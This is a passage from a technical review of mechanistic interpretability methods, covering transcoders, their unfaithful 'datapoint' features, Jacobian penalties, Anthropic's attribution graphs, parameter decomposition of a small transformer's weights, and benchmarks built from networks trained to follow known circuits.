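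A plain sum has a different problem with word order. If the activations for a sentence were just the sum of one vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would be identical. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks combine each item, or filler, with a vector for its role, such as subject or object. The full representation is then

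$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where *f*ᵢ is the vector for a filler, *r*ᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. *W* and *b* reshape the result without changing its basic structure. In a very simple case, A is 1, C is 3, the first position is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1). "CA" becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and "AC" becomes (1, 3).

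McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the representations of small networks that manipulate lists and of seven large language models. When they replaced a network's representation with the formula's output, the network's behaviour changed little. When they edited a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by changing the role of "clever", the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

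A dictionary could represent the same information with a separate feature for every pair of word and role, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". But 50,000 words in 10 roles would need 500,000 features, compared with 50,010 vectors for the words and roles separately. Such a dictionary would also miss what the two "cats" features have in common. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still predicted the representations of sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This result favours the role-filler account. The fitting process learns the vectors, but researchers have to propose the roles, and other ways of combining items with positions might also fit.

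### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose say that a dictionary should still count as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", but not as a complete list of the features a model uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. In their tests, no size was best at everything. A classifier that used a single feature became more accurate with larger dictionaries on some datasets and less accurate on others.

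The best evidence that dictionary features are useful comes from Marks and colleagues. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, about 100 components from the dictionaries explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. This comparison overstates the dictionaries' advantage, because some of those components are error terms that each cover a whole list of activations. But people also rated the features as easier to interpret than neurons. In the circuits, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others mark where an intervening clause ends, which is a plausible way to do the task.

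Marks and colleagues also used features to repair a classifier meant to distinguish professors from nurses. Gender predicted the profession perfectly in its training data, so the classifier could rely on gender. They had a person look through the features it used and switched off the ones that seemed irrelevant to the profession, which improved its performance on people for whom gender was misleading. The repair required features that a person could recognise and that affected the output, but the list of features did not have to be the only possible one.

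This kind of usefulness fits the pluralist view that different purposes can call for different decompositions. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* likewise ties the criteria for a good unit of analysis to the goal. Explaining a behaviour takes units that people can understand, while someone who already has a hypothesis needs units that respond to interventions as the hypothesis predicts, and can use supervised methods to look for them. Sparse autoencoders are most helpful when nobody has a hypothesis yet, and causal abstraction offers the least guidance in that case.

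A claim that the model itself uses a feature still needs a separate test. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and comparing it with finer and coarser alternatives. For the Einstein feature, this could mean changing either the whole feature or only its "scientist" part, and checking whether the model's answers change as each description predicts.

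## Replacing a layer with a copy that works differently

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder is a sparse network that tries to describe the computation. It reads a layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so it can stand in for the layer, which is usually an MLP. For an input *x*, a typical transcoder predicts

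$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x - c_i)\, v_i$$

Each term in the sum is one feature. The vector *w*ᵢ and the threshold *c*ᵢ determine which inputs activate it, and *v*ᵢ is what it adds to the output. Training reduces the prediction error and uses the same kind of sparsity penalty as a sparse autoencoder.

Transcoders make circuits easier to trace. The effect of one sparse autoencoder feature on another in a later layer passes through an MLP, where it depends on which hidden units are active. A transcoder replaces those hidden units with its own features, whose direct effects on later features are weighted sums. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters also did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

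Chris Olah of Anthropic thinks researchers underestimated how big a change it was to move from modelling representation to modelling computation (*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, 2025). Features that are readable and add up to the activations are a valid description of what the activations contain, even if they make the model's computation hard to follow. But a transcoder can be readable and accurate on its training data and still compute the output differently from the layer, so it may give the wrong output on unfamiliar inputs.

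Olah notes that a transcoder's mechanism can diverge only so far from the model's, because the transcoder has to match the model's activations after a single layer. Two sorting procedures that must agree on the list after every step are probably the same procedure. However, his toy model shows that one layer leaves enough room for a different mechanism. He calls the results very preliminary and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

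### A unit for one data point

The real layer in the toy model takes the absolute value of each input, using two ReLU units:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data easily finds the same two units for each input.

Olah then made about 5% of the training data copies of a single point, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed an extra unit, which contributes

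$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

Here *p*·*x* is the sum of the first three inputs. The unit activates when this sum is large enough and adds the same amount to each of the first three outputs. The transcoder's ordinary units for those inputs no longer respond to *p*. Olah calls the extra unit a datapoint feature. It would be correct if the real layer had memorised *p*, as language models probably do with some data, but this layer processes *p* like any other input.

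The datapoint unit appears because of the sparsity penalty. To process *p* as the real layer does, the transcoder needs three active units, while the datapoint unit can produce the same output alone. Olah's penalty levels off as a unit's activation grows, so it roughly counts active units and is about three times as high for the faithful solution. A sparsity penalty likewise favours merging "short" with "starts with S" in a sparse autoencoder. This difference matters more as *p*'s frequency and the penalty's strength increase, and Olah found that the product of the two determines whether a datapoint unit forms.

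The transcoder can be exactly right about *p* and wrong about similar inputs. Suppose λ is 1 and *b* is 2, so that the unit's activation at *p* is 3 − 2 = 1, and suppose the ordinary units for the first three inputs stay off near *p*. The first three outputs are then:

| First three inputs | Real layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0.9 | 1, 1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
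| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |

Each output of the real layer depends only on its own input, whereas lowering any one of the transcoder's three inputs lowers all three outputs. A test on data with many exact copies of *p* and few points near it would barely detect the difference.

### Matching the Jacobian

A layer's Jacobian is a table of how quickly each output changes as each input changes. At *p*, the parts of the two Jacobians that cover the first three inputs and outputs are

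$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal ones in the second matrix are the false dependencies. Olah argues that the Jacobian is a good place to look for a layer's mechanisms. Raw weights are hard to compare because reordering the units, or doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights without changing what the layer does. Neither change affects the Jacobian of a ReLU layer, which combines the input and output weights of the units that are active on a given input.

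He therefore added a penalty to the transcoder's training, equal to the sum of the squared differences between the two Jacobians:

$$\lVert J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

For the matrices above, the penalty is 6, with 1 from each of the six off-diagonal entries. Changing λ would not remove the penalty, because every entry in the transcoder's matrix would equal λ and the penalty would be 3(1 − λ)² + 6λ², which is never less than 2.

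Comparing every entry would be extremely expensive for a real model, so Olah estimates the penalty with random vectors:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\; K\, \lVert J_{\text{layer}}\, v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\, v \rVert^2$$

Multiplying a Jacobian by *v* gives the layer's response to a small change in the direction *v*. This product takes little compute and doesn't require the full matrix. *K* is a scaling constant. In the example, each entry of *v* can be 1 or −1, with *K* set to 1. The two vectors whose entries all have the same sign give 12, and the other six give 4. The average is (2 × 12 + 6 × 4) / 8 = 6, which is the exact penalty.

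With this term in its training, the transcoder no longer developed the datapoint unit, although its units for the first three inputs remained slightly distorted. Olah does not claim this solution is ideal. A transcoder could artificially lower the Jacobian penalty by using units that have large weights but are barely active, which would change the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. A sparsity penalty that roughly counts active units discourages this.

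Matching the Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable in a model with superposition. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong component for that feature and nine weak ones, which are side effects of other features that the same neurons help represent. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would have to reproduce the weak components too, so it is hard to say how closely researchers should try to match it.

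### Perturbing Anthropic's replacement models

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had already explained an 18-layer language model by replacing all its MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest version had 10 million features, with about 88 active at each word or word fragment.

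This replacement model chose the same next token (a word or part of one) as the original on 50% of test prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a replacement of the small model Qwen-3 0.6B, but the two figures aren't comparable. For the 50% figure, Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts where the original model was more than 80% confident, which are presumably the easiest to match. Both figures measure only behavioural faithfulness.

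To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for the prompt. They keep the original model's attention patterns fixed and add the transcoder's errors back as constants, so that every activation matches the original exactly. They then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes include the active features and the words of the prompt, and its arrows show how much each node contributes to later ones. For "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the graph links features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and those features to the output "DAG".

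The added errors guarantee an exact match on the original prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed the activations in both and compared how later activations responded. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the response. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the ordinary activations better but were slightly less faithful under these changes.

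Individual graphs ranked effects reasonably well. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graphs was 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings.

The case studies are more striking, but they are easier tests to pass. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the last digit from the approximate size, but it could not reliably predict the answer after features were suppressed.

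Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are coarse. They usually changed several features at once and chose the layers where the change had the largest effect. Their method also almost guarantees that a feature's direct effect on the next feature in the graph will appear, so only the indirect effects really test the graph.

Cross-layer features can also hide steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain. If the model works through the chain, the shorter explanation is unfaithful. The penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. One feature that writes to two layers therefore incurs a smaller penalty (1.41) than two equally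 active features that write to one layer each (2). The same arithmetic favours absorption.

### Closer copies and known units

Sparsity also limits how well a transcoder's Jacobian can match an MLP's. Each active feature adds one independent way for the output to respond to the input. Near *p*, the real layer's first three outputs respond to their inputs in three independent ways, but the datapoint unit allows only one. An MLP in a language model can have thousands of active hidden units, while a transcoder might have a hundred active features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) points out this mismatch.

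Lindsey, Chen and colleagues try to avoid the problem in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* by replacing features with whole matrices. Each matrix is active only under a certain condition, and when active it multiplies the layer's input to produce part of the output. One matrix can therefore allow hundreds of independent responses. In the 18-layer model, this method matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did with the same number of active parts. The transcoders also became less faithful as they grew, while the new method was more stable.

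Counting active parts favours the new method, because one matrix can replace hundreds of features. Lindsey and colleagues, who describe their work as preliminary, controlled for the total number of parameters, but some of the matrices were hard to interpret. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) introduces a similar method that is more accurate than transcoders at a given sparsity, though a copy can be accurate without using the same mechanism as the original layer.

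Later measurements suggest that the faithful part of a transcoder may be mostly a copy of the model's own neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined a transcoder for Google's Gemma 3 4B. At layer 22, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the original layer's. The features that closely matched a single neuron reached about 0.3 on their own, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. In late layers, keeping the most active neurons and setting the rest to zero matched the original Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did.

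The low score for the remaining features does not prove that they are artefacts. The real Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons, so the measure favours features that copy neurons, and superposition is a reason not to expect a perfect match. Transcoders also found many concepts that no single neuron captured. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents these concepts.

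A model with known units gives a more direct test. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. They then trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, each with 8,192 features, of which eight could be active at a time. The transcoder could therefore have copied the layer exactly.

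| | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.01 | 0.038 |
| Average similarity of each neuron's output vector to the closest learned one | 0.709 | 0.465 |

The transcoder did much better than the sparse autoencoder, which supports the switch to modelling computation. But even with an error of only 1%, some neurons had no closely matching feature. Some of these neurons may rarely activate and so contribute little to the error. Still, low error was not enough to recover all the layer's real parts, even though the transcoder had the right size and form. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the model's own weights instead of training a separate copy.

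### Faithfulness and simplicity

Olah broadly divides concerns about transcoders and sparse autoencoders into faithfulness, which is whether a transcoder captures the model's real mechanisms, and simplicity, which is whether it describes them in the cleanest way. A dictionary that uses many separate features to approximate one multidimensional feature might be accurate but not simple. Olah worries more about unfaithfulness, because it undermines the main reason for studying mechanisms. He describes a lack of simplicity as "more of a tax" on understanding.

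On this division, whether the model uses the explanation's variables is the part of aptness that belongs to faithfulness, while the right level of detail is a matter of simplicity. For instance, we can describe each output of the absolute-value layer with two ReLU units, which shows how the layer is built, or with the single variable |*x*ᵢ|, which is shorter. Both descriptions give the same output for every input and the same Jacobian wherever it is defined, so we can't choose between them by comparing outputs or Jacobians.

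The two concerns are harder to separate in a trained transcoder, and Olah accepts that many criticisms involve both. Lindsey and colleagues discuss features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They consider this description of addition accurate in some sense, but inefficient, and say it misses structure that the model uses. This seems to be a problem of grain, but it is also one of faithfulness if only a few such narrow features can be active at once, because the transcoder then responds wrongly when its input changes.

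A simpler description can also be less faithful. The sparsity penalty is meant to keep explanations short, and in the toy model it rewarded the transcoder for replacing three real units with a single false one. The datapoint unit is a correct and shorter record of what the layer outputs for *p*, but it is false as an explanation of how those outputs depend on the inputs.

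## Splitting a model's weights into components

Olah's transcoder could develop a datapoint unit because nothing ties a transcoder's units to the layer's own weights. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, has proposed a definition that would tie them, under which a decomposition is mechanistically faithful only if every ablation in it corresponds to a possible change to the model's original weights. This definition concerns what would happen if parts of the network were missing, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi's compares intermediate values with activations.

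### A map that should stay whole

Take a layer that multiplies two activations by 5 and has no ReLU:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the activations represent three concepts, A, B and C, along directions 120° apart. A transcoder for this layer can have one feature for each concept, and a researcher can switch off the feature for C without affecting the other two. No change to the four weights can do this, because the three directions add up to zero, so C = −A − B. Any matrix that turns A into 5A and B into 5B must therefore turn C into −5A − 5B = 5C. By Bushnaq's requirement, the layer is one part that scales everything by 5, regardless of how many concepts the activations represent.

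Dividing the weights into one matrix per concept achieves nothing, because every input needs all three matrices. Suppose each matrix takes the part of the activations along its concept's direction and multiplies it by 5. The three matrices then add up to a layer that multiplies by 7.5. Shrinking each by a third corrects the total, but the matrix for A then turns A into only 3.33A, and the matrices for B and C have to supply the rest.

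Parameter decomposition methods assume that the parts add up to the network's weights, which is a stricter condition than Bushnaq's. If a network has three mechanisms, his condition implies only that suitable weights exist for each combination of them. The stricter condition requires the weights for all three together to equal the sum of the weights for each one alone.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

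Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first of these methods in January 2025. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list, θ\*, and looks for parameter components *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, each a list of the same length. The components should add up to θ\*, any one input should need only a few of them, and each should be simple. Training therefore minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

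$$L_{\text{faithfulness}} = \mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta^*, \sum_c P_c\Big)$$

$$L_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\, f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_c s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

The faithfulness term is the average squared difference between the model's weights and the sum of the components. For the minimality term, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on input *x*. It adds up the *k* components with the largest estimates to get κ(*x*), runs the network with κ(*x*) as its weights, and measures how much the output changes.

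In the simplicity term, *s*_c(*x*) is 1 for the components in use and 0 for the rest. The λs are the singular values of each component's matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its input along separate directions. Because *p* is less than 1, the sum roughly counts these directions, so minimising it favours components that use few directions in few layers.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on a small network that compresses five inputs, most of them zero, into two numbers and then tries to recover them:

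$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

*W* has one column for each input, and the five columns form a regular pentagon. When only the third input is active, removing the other four columns hardly changes the output, because they multiply zeros on the way in and the ReLU removes their small contributions on the way out. The natural components are therefore five matrices, each of which keeps one column of *W* and has zeros elsewhere. Unlike the layer that multiplies by 5, *W* receives each input separately, so these matrices add up exactly to *W*.

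The method found all five columns. Its versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the real ones, and 0.996 in a model with 40 inputs and ten hidden dimensions. But the components were too short, at about 89% and 94% of the correct length. Standard matrix decompositions couldn't have found the five columns, because they yield at most two components for a matrix with two rows.

Each component needs as much memory as the whole network, so memory use grows quickly as components are added. The results also depended heavily on settings, especially *k*, which researchers would not normally know in advance for a real model. Goodfire cites both problems as the reasons for developing a replacement.

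### Random ablations in place of a fixed number

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, divide each weight matrix into much smaller pieces called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, like a ROME edit, that reads from one direction, *v*_c, and writes to another, *u*_c. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns. Researchers can later group subcomponents that are used together into full components.

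The new method doesn't need *k* or gradient estimates. It trains a function to predict each subcomponent's causal importance, *g*_c(*x*), from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the subcomponent by

$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\, r_c$$

where *r*_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Training rewards the altered network for matching the original output and penalises high importance values, so the function learns to mark as many subcomponents as possible as removable.

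Ablating subcomponents by random amounts is a stricter test than deleting all the unimportant ones at once. Suppose two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Deleting both changes nothing, so a method that only deleted them together could leave both out of the explanation. Random ablation counts both as important, because the output changes when either one is deleted alone.

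To test the case of the simple linear map, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, in the middle of the five-input network. The method divided *W* into five subcomponents and the identity matrix into two, the smallest number of rank-one matrices that can add up to it. Both are needed for almost every input, so they amount to a single component. In the 40-input version, the method found 40 subcomponents in *W* and ten in the identity matrix. The earlier method failed on this kind of network.

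A third network shows that two different divisions can both add up to the same weights. It has 100 inputs but only 50 hidden units, and for each input *x* it has to output approximately *x* + ReLU(*x*). Both methods divided the matrix leading into the hidden units into 100 pieces, one for each input. In the matrix leading out of the hidden units, the earlier method also found about 100 pieces, but the later method found 50 subcomponents that nearly all became active together. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these as a single component.

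They think the earlier division was wrong because *k* was badly chosen, and the new one reproduces the network's computation more cleanly. But they didn't know the right answer for this matrix beforehand, so this result is weaker evidence than the one for the identity matrix. If the matrix applies one transformation to everything it receives, dividing it further would repeat the mistake of dividing the layer that multiplies by 5, even though "the whole matrix" may seem a disappointing explanation of how 50 units produce 100 outputs.

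### Decomposing a whole language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a third version of the method, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They had trained the model on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention layers and MLPs, but not the matrices that convert text to activations and back.

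They also explain why requiring the components to add up to the weights is a weak requirement by itself. For every text in the training data, we could invent a component that gives the right output for that text alone. We could then add one more component, equal to the original weights minus all the invented ones, and declare it unimportant on every input. The components would add up to the weights exactly, each input would need only one, and every output would be correct. But this would be a lookup table, unrelated to how the network works. Ablating the unimportant components in arbitrary combinations rules it out, because the invented components for other texts would interfere whenever they were left partly on.

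Random ablations test this only on average, and some combinations may do far more damage than a typical one. So during training, the new method also uses a second optimiser, which adjusts the strengths of the unimportant subcomponents to make the output as wrong as possible. It makes three adjustments in each training step and starts the next step with the resulting strengths. Because the subcomponents never add up to the weights exactly, the method treats the remainder as one more component in each matrix, which the optimiser can also ablate.

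The decomposition could have used 38,912 subcomponents but ended with about 10,000 active ones. On average, 205 of these have an importance above zero at each token. The table compares versions of the model without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it predicted text as well as each version.

| Version of the model | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
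|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

An explanation based on the 205 subcomponents therefore describes a model that performs about as well as the original did 12% of the way through training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their results with 10% for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, though such figures are hard to compare between models.

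Adversarial ablation does much more damage. The researchers measured how far the model's predictions diverged from the original's, where 0 means identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging ablation strengths, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. The supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore include sets whose removal ruins the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack. A network may contain many inactive circuits that each add a little noise, and an optimiser could remove only the ones that push in one direction, so the remaining noise no longer cancels out. To limit this, their evaluation forces the optimiser to use the same strengths for all 128 texts in a batch. The divergence of 40.2 occurred despite this restriction, so it is hard to attribute to noise in particular texts. The researchers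 expect that much greater robustness is possible, but can't say how much is enough.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and used them to replace all four MLPs at once. For a given number of active parts, counted in three different ways, their own method gave better predictions than transcoders trained the usual way, to match each layer's output. But their method is trained on the model's final output, which gives it an advantage in this test.

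When they trained the transcoders on the final output too, the advantage disappeared. Performance then depended on whether each transcoder received the original model's activations or activations that contained errors from earlier replacements. These are the increases in prediction loss for transcoders that each replace one layer:

| Method | Same kind of input as in training | The other kind of input |
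|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | As low as 0.18 | About 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | As low as 0.32 | About 1.6 to 2.2 |

The parameter decomposition's increase was between 0.32 and 0.42 with either kind. A transcoder that copied its layer's computation would work with both, so these transcoders seem to have learned to compensate for particular errors. This is good evidence that the transcoders are unfaithful. It is weaker evidence that the subcomponents are faithful, because parameter decomposition trains with many combinations of altered matrices and the comparison does not include transcoders trained on a similar mixture.

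The methods also differ when researchers allow more parts. Transcoders used nearly all the features available to them, as one would expect from feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the maximum number of subcomponents from half to four times the original number, and each time about 6,500 to 7,000 became active. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, the decomposition does not seem to become finer just because the limit is higher.

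### From "princess" to "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction and drew an attribution graph. Its two strongest routes are easy to follow:

- Subcomponents in the first MLP respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the result to the position of "lost", where it favours "her".
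- Subcomponents in the first and third MLPs respond to "lost" as a verb and favour a pronoun as the next word.

When the researchers removed one attention subcomponent at the end of the first route from the full model, its top prediction changed to "his".

The size of the graph depends on how strictly one tests it. A search that only required the chosen subcomponents to produce "her" by themselves found six, which form these two routes. A search that also used random and adversarial ablations kept 150. The table gives the probability of "her" for each set:

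| Subcomponents kept | Other subcomponents removed | Other subcomponents set adversarially |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are enough to produce the right word, but they leave out whatever stops the rest of the model from producing a different one. Someone who tested them only by deleting everything else would miss this and conclude that they explain the prediction. The longer account is better but still incomplete. On their own, its 150 subcomponents predict "her" with near certainty, while the full model gives it a much lower probability, because the search aimed for a high probability rather than one that matched the model's. One subcomponent on the first route also responds to some scientific text, so it isn't only about women.

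For "The prince lost", another search found six subcomponents that produce "his". When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only those six, the model still predicted "his", which suggests that it uses male pronouns by default.

The subcomponents in attention layers usually span several heads. One subcomponent in the second layer is active at nearly every word, and removing it sharply reduced attention to recent words in every head that had attended to them strongly. At least for this behaviour, a subcomponent that spans heads is a better variable than any single head, although Makelov and colleagues treated heads as real parts of a model.

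Each subcomponent writes along one direction, so researchers can also edit the model by changing that direction. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that responds to the start of emoticons and made it write strongly towards the letter "o", so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. With ten examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers describe the example as cherry-picked, because the model has several subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

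### How much the method assumes

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition assumes less about the form of a network's computation than transcoders do. Training a transcoder requires choosing a new architecture, usually a much wider one, whereas any combination of parameter components is a possible set of weights for the original network.

This is right about the architecture, but the ablated model can use different subcomponents at each word, so it may apply different weights to different words in the same sentence. No single edit to the original weights would do that. Bushnaq's requirement therefore holds for the weights at any one word, but not always for the explanation of a whole text.

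The method also makes assumptions, mainly that mechanisms add up in the weights. Consider a unit that computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). If both inputs are 0.8, it outputs 0.6. Removing the weight on either input reduces the output to zero, so neither weight produces part of the output alone. If the two weights belonged to different mechanisms, ablating one would also disrupt the other. Theorists have designed networks whose mechanisms add up despite sharing units, but it's unclear how far trained networks resemble them. Bushnaq and colleagues have preliminary evidence that subcomponents interact less at MLP units than they might in the worst case, but they call it "far from definitive".

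Another assumption is that a simple mechanism consists of few rank-one pieces. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that measuring complexity by counting these pieces gives layers a special status, since the same computation can count as more complex if it is spread over two layers. According to the 2026 paper, there is still no principled measure of a subcomponent's simplicity, and a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation.

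### What sets the size of a component

Choices in the training objective partly determine the grain. Some rank-one subcomponents in early versions handled two unrelated computations, and the penalty on importance gave no reason to separate them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use:

$$\sum_c n_c \log_2(1 + n_c)$$

Here *n*_c is roughly the number of tokens in a batch for which the subcomponent matters. One subcomponent that matters for 1,000 tokens adds about 9,970 to the penalty, while two that matter for 500 each add about 8,970 together. The penalty therefore favours splitting the larger subcomponent in two, as long as both halves still reproduce the output. The formula was chosen largely by trial and error, and too small a penalty left fewer subcomponents with more mixed roles.

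Grouping subcomponents into full components requires another choice, the value of α, which sets how strongly the grouping procedure penalizes large groups. If there are 10,000 components and α is 10, the procedure merges two equally common subcomponents when each matters in more than about 60% of the cases where the other does. If α is 60, the threshold is about 90%. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups in their analysis, because most subcomponents were interpretable individually.

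The penalty on importance is one of the most sensitive settings. Too strong a penalty makes the ablated model perform badly, and too weak a penalty leaves too many subcomponents active. In the 2025 experiments, too strong a penalty also appeared to split the matrix that should have stayed whole. The researchers later found that the splitting mostly disappeared when they stopped the ablation strengths from going below zero, so it came largely from a detail of the training procedure. The learning rates of the main optimiser and the adversarial one also need extensive tuning.

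The method still requires a lot of compute. The network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, judging by its published dimensions, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. Training the decomposition also took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as training the language model. The paper lists scaling the method up as a goal and suggests that decomposing a model for only one kind of text could reduce the compute needed.

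Even with the same settings, the method finds different subcomponents when the random seed changes. The directions that subcomponents read from or write to had an average similarity of only about 0.5 to their closest counterparts in other runs. Transcoders with their usual training scored 0.81 when each replaced one layer, but those trained on the final output scored only 0.44. The number of active subcomponents is much more stable than their identity. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a network may have a range of equally good, mechanistically faithful decompositions rather than one correct set of mechanisms.

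## Testing decompositions against known answers and new inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues could not check their subcomponents against the language model's real mechanisms, because nobody knows what those mechanisms are. Researchers can get around this problem by trying the tests on systems whose correct variables they already know. They can also check whether a set of variables helps predict what a model will do on inputs that were not used to find those variables.

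### Networks trained to follow a known circuit

The tool Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know which components carry out each step. But most of these weights are zero, and a method that works on such a network may fail on an ordinary one. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small but more realistic transformers to follow known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 came from Tracr and one is a simplified circuit for indirect object identification.

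Researchers can train a network to follow a circuit by assigning some of the network's components to the circuit's variables, performing matching interchange interventions on the network and the circuit, and rewarding the network for giving the output that the circuit predicts. This training doesn't check the unassigned components. Suppose a network should compute 3*x* + 2, and its three units hold 3*x*, *x* and −*x*. The network outputs their sum plus 2, and only the first unit is assigned to the circuit. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 4, swapping in the first unit's source value gives 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14, as the circuit predicts. But swapping in the second unit's source value changes the output from 5 to 8, although this swap should have no effect.

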